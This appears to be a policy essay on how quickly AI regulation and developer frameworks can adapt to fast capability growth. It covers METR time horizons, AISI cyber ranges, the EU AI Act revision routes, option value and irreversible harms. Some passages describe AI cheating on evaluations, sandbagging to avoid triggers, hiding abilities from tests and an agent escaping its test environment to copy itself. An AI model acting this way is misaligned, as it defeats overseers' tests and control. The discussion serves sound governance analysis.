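The bottom row covers six years, the cycle for river basin plans under the Water Framework Directive, and should not be read as a forecast. A model that starts with a 16-hour horizon would end with one of about four million hours, or 2,000 years of full-time work, and it is hard to imagine a task that long. The result is also very sensitive to *D*. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under different assumptions about the human times. But lengthening *D* by 10%, from 4 to 4.4 months, cuts the six-year growth factor by two thirds, to about 84,000.

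The first row is more useful. Even a yearly review, which is fast by legal standards, would cover models whose horizon had grown severalfold since the evidence came in. To keep that growth within a factor of four, regulators would have to complete the whole cycle within two doubling times, or eight months at the faster rate.

### What the formula leaves out

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, but harm also depends on other things. An agent that can do eight times as much does not cause eight times the damage if its safeguards hold, or if defenders use similar agents to find their own weak points first. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they have complete instructions and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also warned in May that the tasks it had at the time could not reliably measure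 time horizons above 16 hours.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

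Steady progress can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that manages each step 60% of the time completes the attack in about 0.6% of attempts. If it improves to 95% per step, it completes the attack in about 60% of attempts. Officials who looked only at completed attacks would see almost no threat until a serious one appeared a model or two later.

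*D* may also be shrinking. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this estimate and reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If *D* fell from four months to two, a one-year cycle would allow the 64-fold growth that now takes two years.

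Many rules do not need to change every time models improve. A duty to test models before release makes as much sense for a model that can handle month-long tasks as for one limited to hour-long tasks. Specific tests, thresholds and safeguards go out of date much faster. Legislators can therefore put the lasting duties in legislation and leave these details to a body that can change them quickly, as the AI Act partly does.

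### Britain's test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run.

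GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models beat it the first time it was used for testing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

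The result overstates what an attacker could do with the public version. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with its safeguards off, so the contrast between the models is still informative.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut this estimate to 4.7 months. Over the seven months from April to November, task length would multiply by 1.8 at the first rate and by 2.8 at the second. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that two models tested in the spring then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though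 it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

Neither figure gives a prediction for Zero Energy, because a network is not a task of known length. The episode does show that a test can take longer to build than it stays useful. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.4 during the five months people spend building a range, so the builders have to design it for models well beyond the ones they know. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law would probably do worse than AISI, which works closely with developers and employs specialists in this subject.

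### Do AI's effects arrive as fast as its abilities?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they argue that a new ability won't matter much until people and organisations change how they work, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to retrain its staff, connect the model to patients' records and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If this argument is right, regulators should compare *T* with the years such changes take, and a review every two or three years may be fast enough.

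They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. METR's update supports this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers similar evidence by comparing estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

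A constant gap of that size would only delay the problem. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which implies a longer *D* for ordinary work.

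The argument about adoption is persuasive for hiring software, schools and medicine, but much weaker for the disasters that frontier rules are meant to prevent. A criminal group can adopt a better hacking agent without the retraining a hospital would need, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own test, before any customer had adopted the internal model responsible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better defences would help here too, but hospitals and small companies have to put them in place, and the argument about adoption implies that this takes time.

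### The official routes for revision

The AI Act, its Code and California's SB 53 all provide for revision, at very different speeds.

| Route | When | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, yearly review | Every year | Banned practices and the list of high-risk uses |
| AI Act, evaluation of supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | How authorities supervise and enforce the Act |
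| AI Act, general review | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Any part of the Act |
| AI Act, delegated acts | At any time | The computing threshold and criteria for systemic risk |
| Code of Practice | No date fixed in the Act | What signatories commit to |
| SB 53, state review | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Recommendations on which models and developers to cover |
| Developers' frameworks | At least yearly under SB 53 | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |

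The reviews rarely change the rules on their own. In the general review, the Commission writes a report and may propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council must then pass. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If evidence arrived just after one review, the next would be four years away, and an amendment would take about eighteen months more even if it took half as long as the Act. The total delay of about five and a half years is close to the six-year row in the table of growth rates.

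The EU first amended the Act without waiting for a scheduled review. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, now Regulation 2026/1744, in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on it in May 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Buscemi and colleagues also cite the omnibus for the later sandbox deadline.

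This was a sensible response to a practical problem, but it taught officials nothing about whether the high-risk rules work, because those rules had not yet applied to anyone. The omnibus contains a better example of fast learning. Around the turn of the year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Within about five months, legislators had agreed to add a ban on AI systems for making such images to the package. They could act this quickly because an amending law was already on its way through Parliament and hardly anyone defended the practice. A dispute over how much testing developers must do would take longer to settle.

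SB 53's yearly review starts earlier but can only produce recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and on the usual legislative calendar, a change recommended then would take effect in January 2028.

Under the Code, signatories must reassess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These are the shortest fixed intervals in any of the instruments, and they apply to the companies' documents, which contain the detailed thresholds.

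### How three developers changed their frameworks

Anthropic has revised its policy most often. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its stricter security standard to no longer require protecting a model's weights from theft by sophisticated insiders. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it protected under that standard. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy went further and dropped the commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready. Anthropic would now consider a delay mainly if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

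One reason Anthropic gave was that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections alone. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. In exchange, it took on new duties, such as publishing a risk report every few months. The July 2026 version defines a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up, and Anthropic may already be close to it.

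OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of a model that still rated Critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version allows development to continue under safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, on the grounds that OpenAI would handle it through its rules for models and users. A new clause lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The same version was stricter in other ways, requiring written reports on safeguards and adding research into dangers such as models that hide their abilities. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also tightened its monitoring of internal tests, this time because of a specific failure.

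Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework in 2025. In February it recommended security levels for each dangerous capability and set out an approach to models that might deceive their developers. It warned that one company's security would do much less good if others did not take similar steps. The September version added harmful manipulation as a risk and extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Google said it was drawing on research and discussions with outside experts.

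### Learning or retreat?

Companies should revise their frameworks as they learn, so a weaker promise is not in itself a sign of bad faith. A useful check is whether the company would have made the same change if all its rivals had been equally careful. OpenAI would presumably have wanted better monitors after the break-in whatever Google was doing. Anthropic's complaint about unclear tests also passes this check, because thresholds that nobody can apply are bad rules in any market. Dropping the pause fails it, since much of the argument for dropping it depended on what other companies would do.

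That argument may still be correct. If one of five similar developers stops for six months and the other four do not, dangerous models arrive at about the same time, and the most cautious company has less influence over them. But this is a collective action problem. The company has learned that it cannot keep the promise alone. That is a reason for a common rule, which a company cannot create by revising its own policy.

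OpenAI's clause carries a related danger, because a company that stays slightly stricter than its least careful rival will still lower its standards as that rival does. The required public statement would at least let outsiders see this happen.

Timing is another clue. If a company loosens a standard just before a model would have to meet it, people may suspect that the model prompted the change, even if engineers had been discussing it for months. The strongest safeguard would be to have someone else judge the change, as reviewers do when a unit departs from a rolling rule. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for a material change, but nobody has to accept or reject those reasons. The AI Office could take on that role for signatories of the Code, since it receives their updated frameworks.

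### How rare planned revision is

Governments seldom build learning into regulation from the start. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation and found few programmes that both revised their rules as knowledge improved and took steps to produce that knowledge.

One of their main examples was the limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. When the agency set its first standard for these particles in 1997, the evidence of harm was disputed, so Congress paid for a research programme and the National Academies advised on its priorities. Later studies largely confirmed the danger. The EPA tightened the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

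Even this programme ran late. The particle standard of 1987 was not revised until 1997, after the American Lung Association had sued to force a review, and then again in 2006. People died because of these delays of four or five years, but the research was still valid because particles harmed people in the same way in 2006 as in 1997. Evidence about AI models goes out of date faster. The survey is also fairly old and covers only one country. The EU has since made review clauses routine, though it is still easier to write a clause that requires a report than to design a programme that finds out whether the rule works.

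### Rules triggered by a measured capability

Legislators can save time by deciding in advance. They might require a developer to keep a model's weights under stronger security once the model passes a certain test. Comparing and deciding then happen before the event, and only observing, reporting and applying remain afterwards. In the Hugging Face example, deciding in advance would reduce *T* from almost 18 months to just under six, even with a wait for 1 January 2027.

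Developers' frameworks already contain such triggers, such as Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when overall capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, concludes from the public report that the company has probably met it already.

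METR's central estimate was a twofold speed-up, exactly at the threshold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the threshold had been met. A rule can settle this beforehand by specifying how to treat uncertainty. A duty that applied as soon as the upper end of the range reached two would start early and sometimes unnecessarily, while one that waited for the lower end to reach two would almost certainly start late.

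Outsiders can't check a trigger that depends on secret data, so a public rule would also need an official body with the right to see all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially in a report on AI R&D acceleration.

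Models may also distort the measurement. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that finds the answers has not shown the ability the test was meant to measure, and testers have to notice this before they record a pass. It would be worse if a model deliberately did badly, because the trigger would not go off.

Finally, a trigger works only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure, and only if the response is ready. OpenAI's response was not ready when GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

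### Power to update the rules without a new law

Triggers need updating, and a regulator with delegated powers can update them. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. They can extend this period to six months. If drafting and consultation take another six months, the whole process would take nine to twelve months, compared with perhaps eighteen for an amendment to the Act.

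Delegation can be slow. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules and found that agencies had taken about four years on average to complete them. Agencies have to publish a proposal, answer comments and prepare for lawsuits. These steps protect people from arbitrary rules, and some also bring in information, so removing them all would be a mistake. It would be better to match the procedure to the size of the change. Replacing an out-of-date test with a harder one could need only a short consultation, while a new duty to stop training should need much more.

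A regulator with the power to revise rules quickly also needs evidence on which to base the revisions. An office that can change a threshold in nine months but has 38 people to supervise the whole industry may lack the time to find out what the new threshold should be. New York's office will be able to write rules from January 2027, but it will depend largely on documents that developers write about themselves, so it could revise its rules often and learn very little.

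Changing tests every few months can also create problems. Smaller developers may spend their time catching up with the rules, and nobody can compare this year's results with last year's. Regulators can reduce these problems by running the old and new tests side by side for a while, as METR did when it enlarged its set of tasks and checked whether the trend in its results had changed.

### Radical optionality

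In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI propose that governments prepare to regulate AI before they know what the rules should be. They see a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but Winter and Bullock think the systems' military uses will make some government oversight inevitable. They therefore want governments to hire experts, gain access to information and pass laws granting flexible powers now, while avoiding heavy rules in the short term.

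The case against writing detailed rules early is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home copying of digital music, and the spread of personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Regulations are also hard to change once people have adapted to them. But waiting is risky too, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers take years. If governments begin only once the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

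The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money and political effort that helped, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of preventing a loss of $1 trillion. Its expected benefit is $50 billion, five times the cost. This calculation is convincing if the 5% is right, but the same reasoning can justify nearly any programme for which somebody can imagine a large enough disaster. Staffing is probably a tighter limit than money, because an agency competes for people whom AI companies pay extremely well, and those people need time to learn how to be regulators.

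The proposal fits the timing problem well because preparation shortens every part of the cycle. Inspectors with access observe more, a secure channel speeds up reporting, and standing powers mean a legislature doesn't have to start afresh. The proposal also addresses McCray, Oye and Petersen's finding, since a government that rarely revises its rules has good reason to keep the early ones light.

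Experimentalists would disagree with part of this position because they think officials learn to regulate by regulating, comparing the results and correcting their mistakes. An agency that collects reports for five years without requiring anything may understand models thoroughly and still not know which requirements work. Light duties that vary between developers would give it some practice with little burden. Winter and Bullock already support transparency laws, so the two positions are not far apart.

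A harder question is who decides when to act. Winter and Bullock want governments to do so "if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". By then, developers will be richer, more people will depend on their products, and someone will be paid to offer an innocent explanation for each warning sign. Governments could make the decision easier by agreeing on some triggers in advance, while companies still don't know which of them the triggers would affect. Otherwise, even a well-prepared agency may wait for proof, which for some dangers would come only with the disaster itself.

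## Errors that cannot be undone

Each step of the experimentalist cycle depends on people being able to notice a mistake and then do something different. If a mistake kills the people who would have learned from it, or leaves them no way to change course, the cycle cannot continue.

Experimentalism can cope with the loss of one local unit, because the others can learn from it, but not with the loss of all of them at once. When an explosion destroys a chemical plant, for example, the operators of other plants can study what went wrong and change their methods.

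The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this objection to humanity as a whole in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He calls a disaster "endurable" if people can recover from it and "terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is the risk of a disaster that would be terminal for everybody. People learned to handle plagues, earthquakes and industrial accidents because they lived through many of them. With existential risks, Bostrom writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before any harm occurs.

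His first man-made example is the atomic bomb test of July 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely find out by trying, so they calculated whether such a reaction could sustain itself and concluded that it could not. People can learn about some errors without making them, if they understand the physics well enough. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting, before they train a model, what it will be able to do.

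An experimentalist can accept Bostrom's argument and still use trial and error for harms that are endurable in his sense, as most harms from AI are. But someone has to judge before each trial whether the errors it risks are endurable.

### Harms and decisions

An irreversible harm can be small. If a water authority lets a rare snail die out in one valley, nobody can bring it back, but the authority can protect the snails in the next valley. Deaths in air crashes are irreversible, but investigators made aviation safer by studying the crashes.

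A catastrophe can be largely reversible. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 financial crisis, yet most economies recovered and governments rewrote their banking rules. Bostrom considers even a world war fought with conventional weapons endurable for humanity, though he stresses that this does not make it acceptable.

Some decisions cannot be reversed, whether or not they do any harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or fix flaws in them, and users can train away the safeguards. This matters little if the model is weak. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter or switch the model off, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

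| | People can recover from the harm | People cannot recover from the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer can withdraw the model** | A hosted chatbot gives bad tax advice | A hosted model helps someone start a deadly pandemic before the developer notices |
| **Developer cannot withdraw the model** | Spammers use published weights | Someone uses published weights to start a deadly pandemic |

Trial and error works well in the top left cell and not at all in the bottom right. In the bottom left, people can still learn from errors, but they can apply the lesson only to the next model. The top right cell is easy to overlook because an off switch is reassuring, even though it cannot stop harm that spreads by itself.

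Dependence can also make a decision hard to reverse. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "practically irreversible" for changes that come about when people's lives depend on a technology. A country could still remove chatbots from its schools after ten years, but by then teachers might have built every lesson around them. Such dependence grows slowly, so regulators have time to notice it, but reversing course gets harder each year they wait.

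### Is it worth waiting?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed a way to calculate when someone should put off an irreversible step. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. It cannot restore the valley afterwards, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits treats the choice as now or never, so it leaves out what the government might learn by waiting.

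The value of that learning is the quasi-option value of waiting. The OECD explains that it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even a government that cared only about the average outcome should take it into account.

In a simple example, releasing an AI model earns 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer waits one period, tests will reveal for certain whether it is.

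First suppose that the developer can stop the harm after one period, at a cost of 50. The expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1. The developer earns 10 in the first period and expects 9.8 in the second, when it has a 98% chance of still selling the model, so it should release now. Now suppose that nobody can stop the harm and the loss is 5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, far more than the 20 that the model could earn.

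| Choice | Loss of 50, stoppable | Loss of 5,000, unstoppable |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 18.8 | −80 |
| Test for one period, release only if safe | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

In the second case the developer should wait. Without the tests, its best choice would be never to release the model, so learning before release is worth 9.8. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, the model would be just as likely to be dangerous in the second period, and waiting would have no value.

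The developer might instead run a trial on 1% of users during the first period. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of the standard conclusions change when people can take partial steps like this. If the harm scales with the number of users, the expected loss from the trial is 1% of 100, or 1. If the trial is also as informative as the tests, the developer comes out ahead by 8.9 overall. But if any exposure brings the whole loss, because one user is enough to start a pandemic, the expected loss from the trial is 100, the same as from a full release.

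These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows well for frontier models. If the danger is 0.2% instead of 2%, releasing now and waiting are almost equally good (10 against 9.98). Estimates of a catastrophic risk can easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

The quality of the tests matters just as much. Suppose they catch 90% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. There would still be a 0.2% chance that the model is dangerous and passes. The expected loss would be 10 and the expected earnings 9.82, so the developer would do slightly better never to release the model. With tests that catch 99%, waiting is worth 8.8. A model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities could therefore remove most of the value of waiting.

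### Models of learning and adoption

By contrast, Yair Listokin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008) that when policies are reversible, a government should sometimes choose the one with more uncertain results, even if its expected benefit is lower. The government can keep the policy if it succeeds and drop it if it fails.

Suppose a proven school programme brings a benefit of 5 a year. A new one is equally likely to bring a benefit of 20 or do harm worth 16 each year, an average benefit of 2. Over ten years, the proven programme brings 50. A government that tries the new one for a year, and returns to the proven one if it does harm, can expect about 115. If the government could not drop the new programme, it could expect only 20. Much of the attraction of experimentalism comes from cases like this, where the advantage depends entirely on being able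 to stop.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the harder case, in which some users cannot stop using a technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, the damage in each sector using it is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

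They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. In their illustration, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

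A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed the value of what the technology produces. The possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, and so many of the benefits lie in the future that a delay of a few years gives up relatively little. If the possible harm is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can always improve on no regulation by leaving low-risk sectors free to use the technology and barring the others from it until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised testing. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not the exact probability of disaster.

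In this model, people learn about the risk only by waiting to see whether a disaster happens, and they learn slowly. If the estimated chance of a disaster starts at 20%, it falls to 19.2% after one year without one and to 8.4% after 20 years. AI developers replace their models long before enough time has passed to change the estimate much. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, for simplicity, that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Experimentalists think people learn mainly by trying things, and much of what developers know about AI agents comes from running them. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this kind of learning to future work.

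Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale it back down. The firm may gain more than society does if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is bad, and it may know things that the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that rises as evidence comes in. The firm may always go more slowly than the cap allows, and might do so if it has private reasons to worry.

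They also prove that, among the policies offering this protection, the speed limit is the only one the regulator will have no reason to abandon later. This matters because a firm that expects a regulator to give in has little reason to respect a limit. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), contains a related result for research, where a fixed tax combined with a hard quota on experiments gave the best guarantee.

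*Technology Speed Limits* and Acemoglu and Lensman's paper both recommend partial steps, and both assume that a technology used on a tiny scale can do only a tiny amount of harm. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation or job losses, but it excludes cases where a single user could cause the whole loss. Neither result therefore shows that a small trial is safe when one escape or one weapon could do so.

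Waiting can also help if people use the time to make a model safer, even if they learn nothing about whether it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension. In the two-period example, safety work would have to cut the danger from 2% to 0.2% for a release in the second period just to break even.

### When the rule is hard to undo

Opponents of early regulation also argue from option value. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation, told the White House science office that governments should gather evidence before "imposing irreversible regulatory costs". Companies that have spent money on factories or compliance departments to suit a rule cannot recover that money if lawmakers repeal it. In the meantime, ICLE wants agencies to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products.

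Rules tend to last. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that institutions favour stability over revision.

Lawmakers can use the formula to compare this cost with the harm. Suppose a testing rule costs developers 10 a year and would take five years to repeal if it proved useless, for a total cost of 50. At a 2% chance of losing 5,000, the expected loss is 100, so the rule is worth having if it prevents that loss. At a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is only 25, and the government should wait. A rule that is hard to repeal therefore needs a greater danger to justify it, but the difficulty of repeal alone does not determine whether to adopt it.

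ICLE also wants future AI rules to be reviewed periodically and to expire unless lawmakers renew them. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for waiting, because a rule that ends by itself is much easier to undo. By Listokin's reasoning, such a rule is a good candidate for a trial.

ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for the people on board, except after a serious incident, until there had been enough flights to learn from. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits this approach with helping to create a thriving industry and supplying regulators with evidence. But a decision to wait can be as hard to revisit as a rule. Congress has extended the ban several times, including a 2024 extension to 2028.

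The law let passengers accept a high risk for themselves, but the agency still licensed launches and protected people on the ground. The worst risks from frontier AI fall on people who never agreed to them and may never have used a model, so these people are more like those under the rocket's path than its passengers. The precedent supports freedom to experiment only where other people's safety is already protected.

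### How dangerous organisations learn

Experimentalists reply to Bostrom that people who do very dangerous work have learned for decades without waiting for the worst to happen. Sabel and Simon take several of their working practices from high-reliability organisations, such as those in aviation and nuclear power.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied such organisations in the 1980s, including the crews of American aircraft carriers. These crews launch and land planes on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Many of the sailors are barely out of school, and a large share of them leave each year. Anyone on the deck who sees a danger can stop a landing, whatever their rank. A sailor on the *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found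 the tool, and then commended the sailor.

The crew learned from a lost tool and did not need a ship to burn first. This is the experimentalists' best answer to the objection that some errors cannot be undone, because it shows that people can learn from small errors without suffering the disaster they fear. It works if disasters begin with small problems that somebody can see, and if people report them.

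Others doubt that it works reliably. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another quickly and in unexpected ways. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised an alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found that the military often explained such events away or kept them secret instead of learning from them. He concluded that the United States had avoided an accidental nuclear war partly through luck.

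The analogy with AI holds best for a developer's daily operations. Its staff run a very large number of tests, and an agent that probes the edge of its test environment is much like a tool left on the deck. A developer could let any employee halt a test and reward them for doing so, even if the alarm proved false.

The comparison with aircraft carriers holds less well for the models themselves. Carrier crews land the same types of aircraft for decades and know exactly what a safe landing looks like. The organisations the Berkeley researchers studied understood their equipment extremely well and were wary of untried methods. Frontier developers earn their money by building systems with abilities that nobody has seen before. They also risk losing customers if they pause, a pressure a navy does not face when it stops flying for an afternoon.

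### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the experimentalists' best example of governing a global danger. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor use the treaty as a model in *Fixing the Climate* (2022).

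Governments agreed to the treaty before they knew how industry would replace the chemicals. At first they required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Committees of engineers, many of them from companies that used CFCs, then looked for substitutes in each sector. Electronics firms, for instance, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC. Some switched to a solvent made from citrus peel, and others found ways to solder that left nothing to clean. As the committees reported success, governments moved from a 50% cut to a full phase-out, and then brought the deadline forward to 1996. Where a committee found no substitute, as with asthma inhalers, governments allowed temporary exemptions.

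The treaty also contained a penalty default. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries risked losing their supply. A fund paid poorer countries' costs. Use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

Like published model weights, CFCs cannot be recalled once they are released, and they can stay in the air for a century. The Montreal Protocol shows that people can learn by trial and error even when each release is irrevocable, provided that each release does only a little damage. A company that took two years too long to find a substitute made the ozone layer only slightly thinner.

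Governments also had advantages that they lack with AI. Satellites and ground stations measured the ozone layer directly, so everyone could see whether the treaty was working. Scientists knew which chemicals to ban, and the largest producers could sell the replacements. A developer told to phase out dangerous abilities may find that those abilities also make its model useful. For example, a model that finds security flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers.

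The Montreal Protocol is good evidence for experimentalism where harm builds up with use and people can measure it, as with fraud or the spread of fake images, but it is poor evidence about harm that arrives all at once.

### Limits around the experiments

These cases suggest setting fixed limits around the worst outcomes and allowing free experiment inside those limits. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener wrote for the George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, offers some parts of such a design. They recommend rules that change with the evidence as the default for new technologies, but treat extreme outcomes, or "tail risks", separately. They advise regulators to first specify which extreme outcome they mean, and then prepare for it with methods such as scenario planning.

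In a scenario exercise, a team might describe step by step how an agent could leave its test environment, obtain money and rent computers to copy itself onto. Each step suggests a limit, such as a ban on giving agents under test access to payment systems. But the exercise can only cover what the team imagines, and Bostrom's list of ways humanity might end includes an entry for "something unforeseen".

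Genetic engineering is an early example of the combined design. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because a modified bacterium might spread a disease. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on conditions for resuming. The US government's 1976 rules prohibited the most worrying experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment. Scientists also used weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

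Researchers then tested the danger by putting the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The government relaxed the rules as similar results accumulated. The limits stayed in place while people learned, and the evidence for loosening them came from work done within them. But the biologists could destroy the bacteria after each experiment, and the bacteria could not look for a way out.

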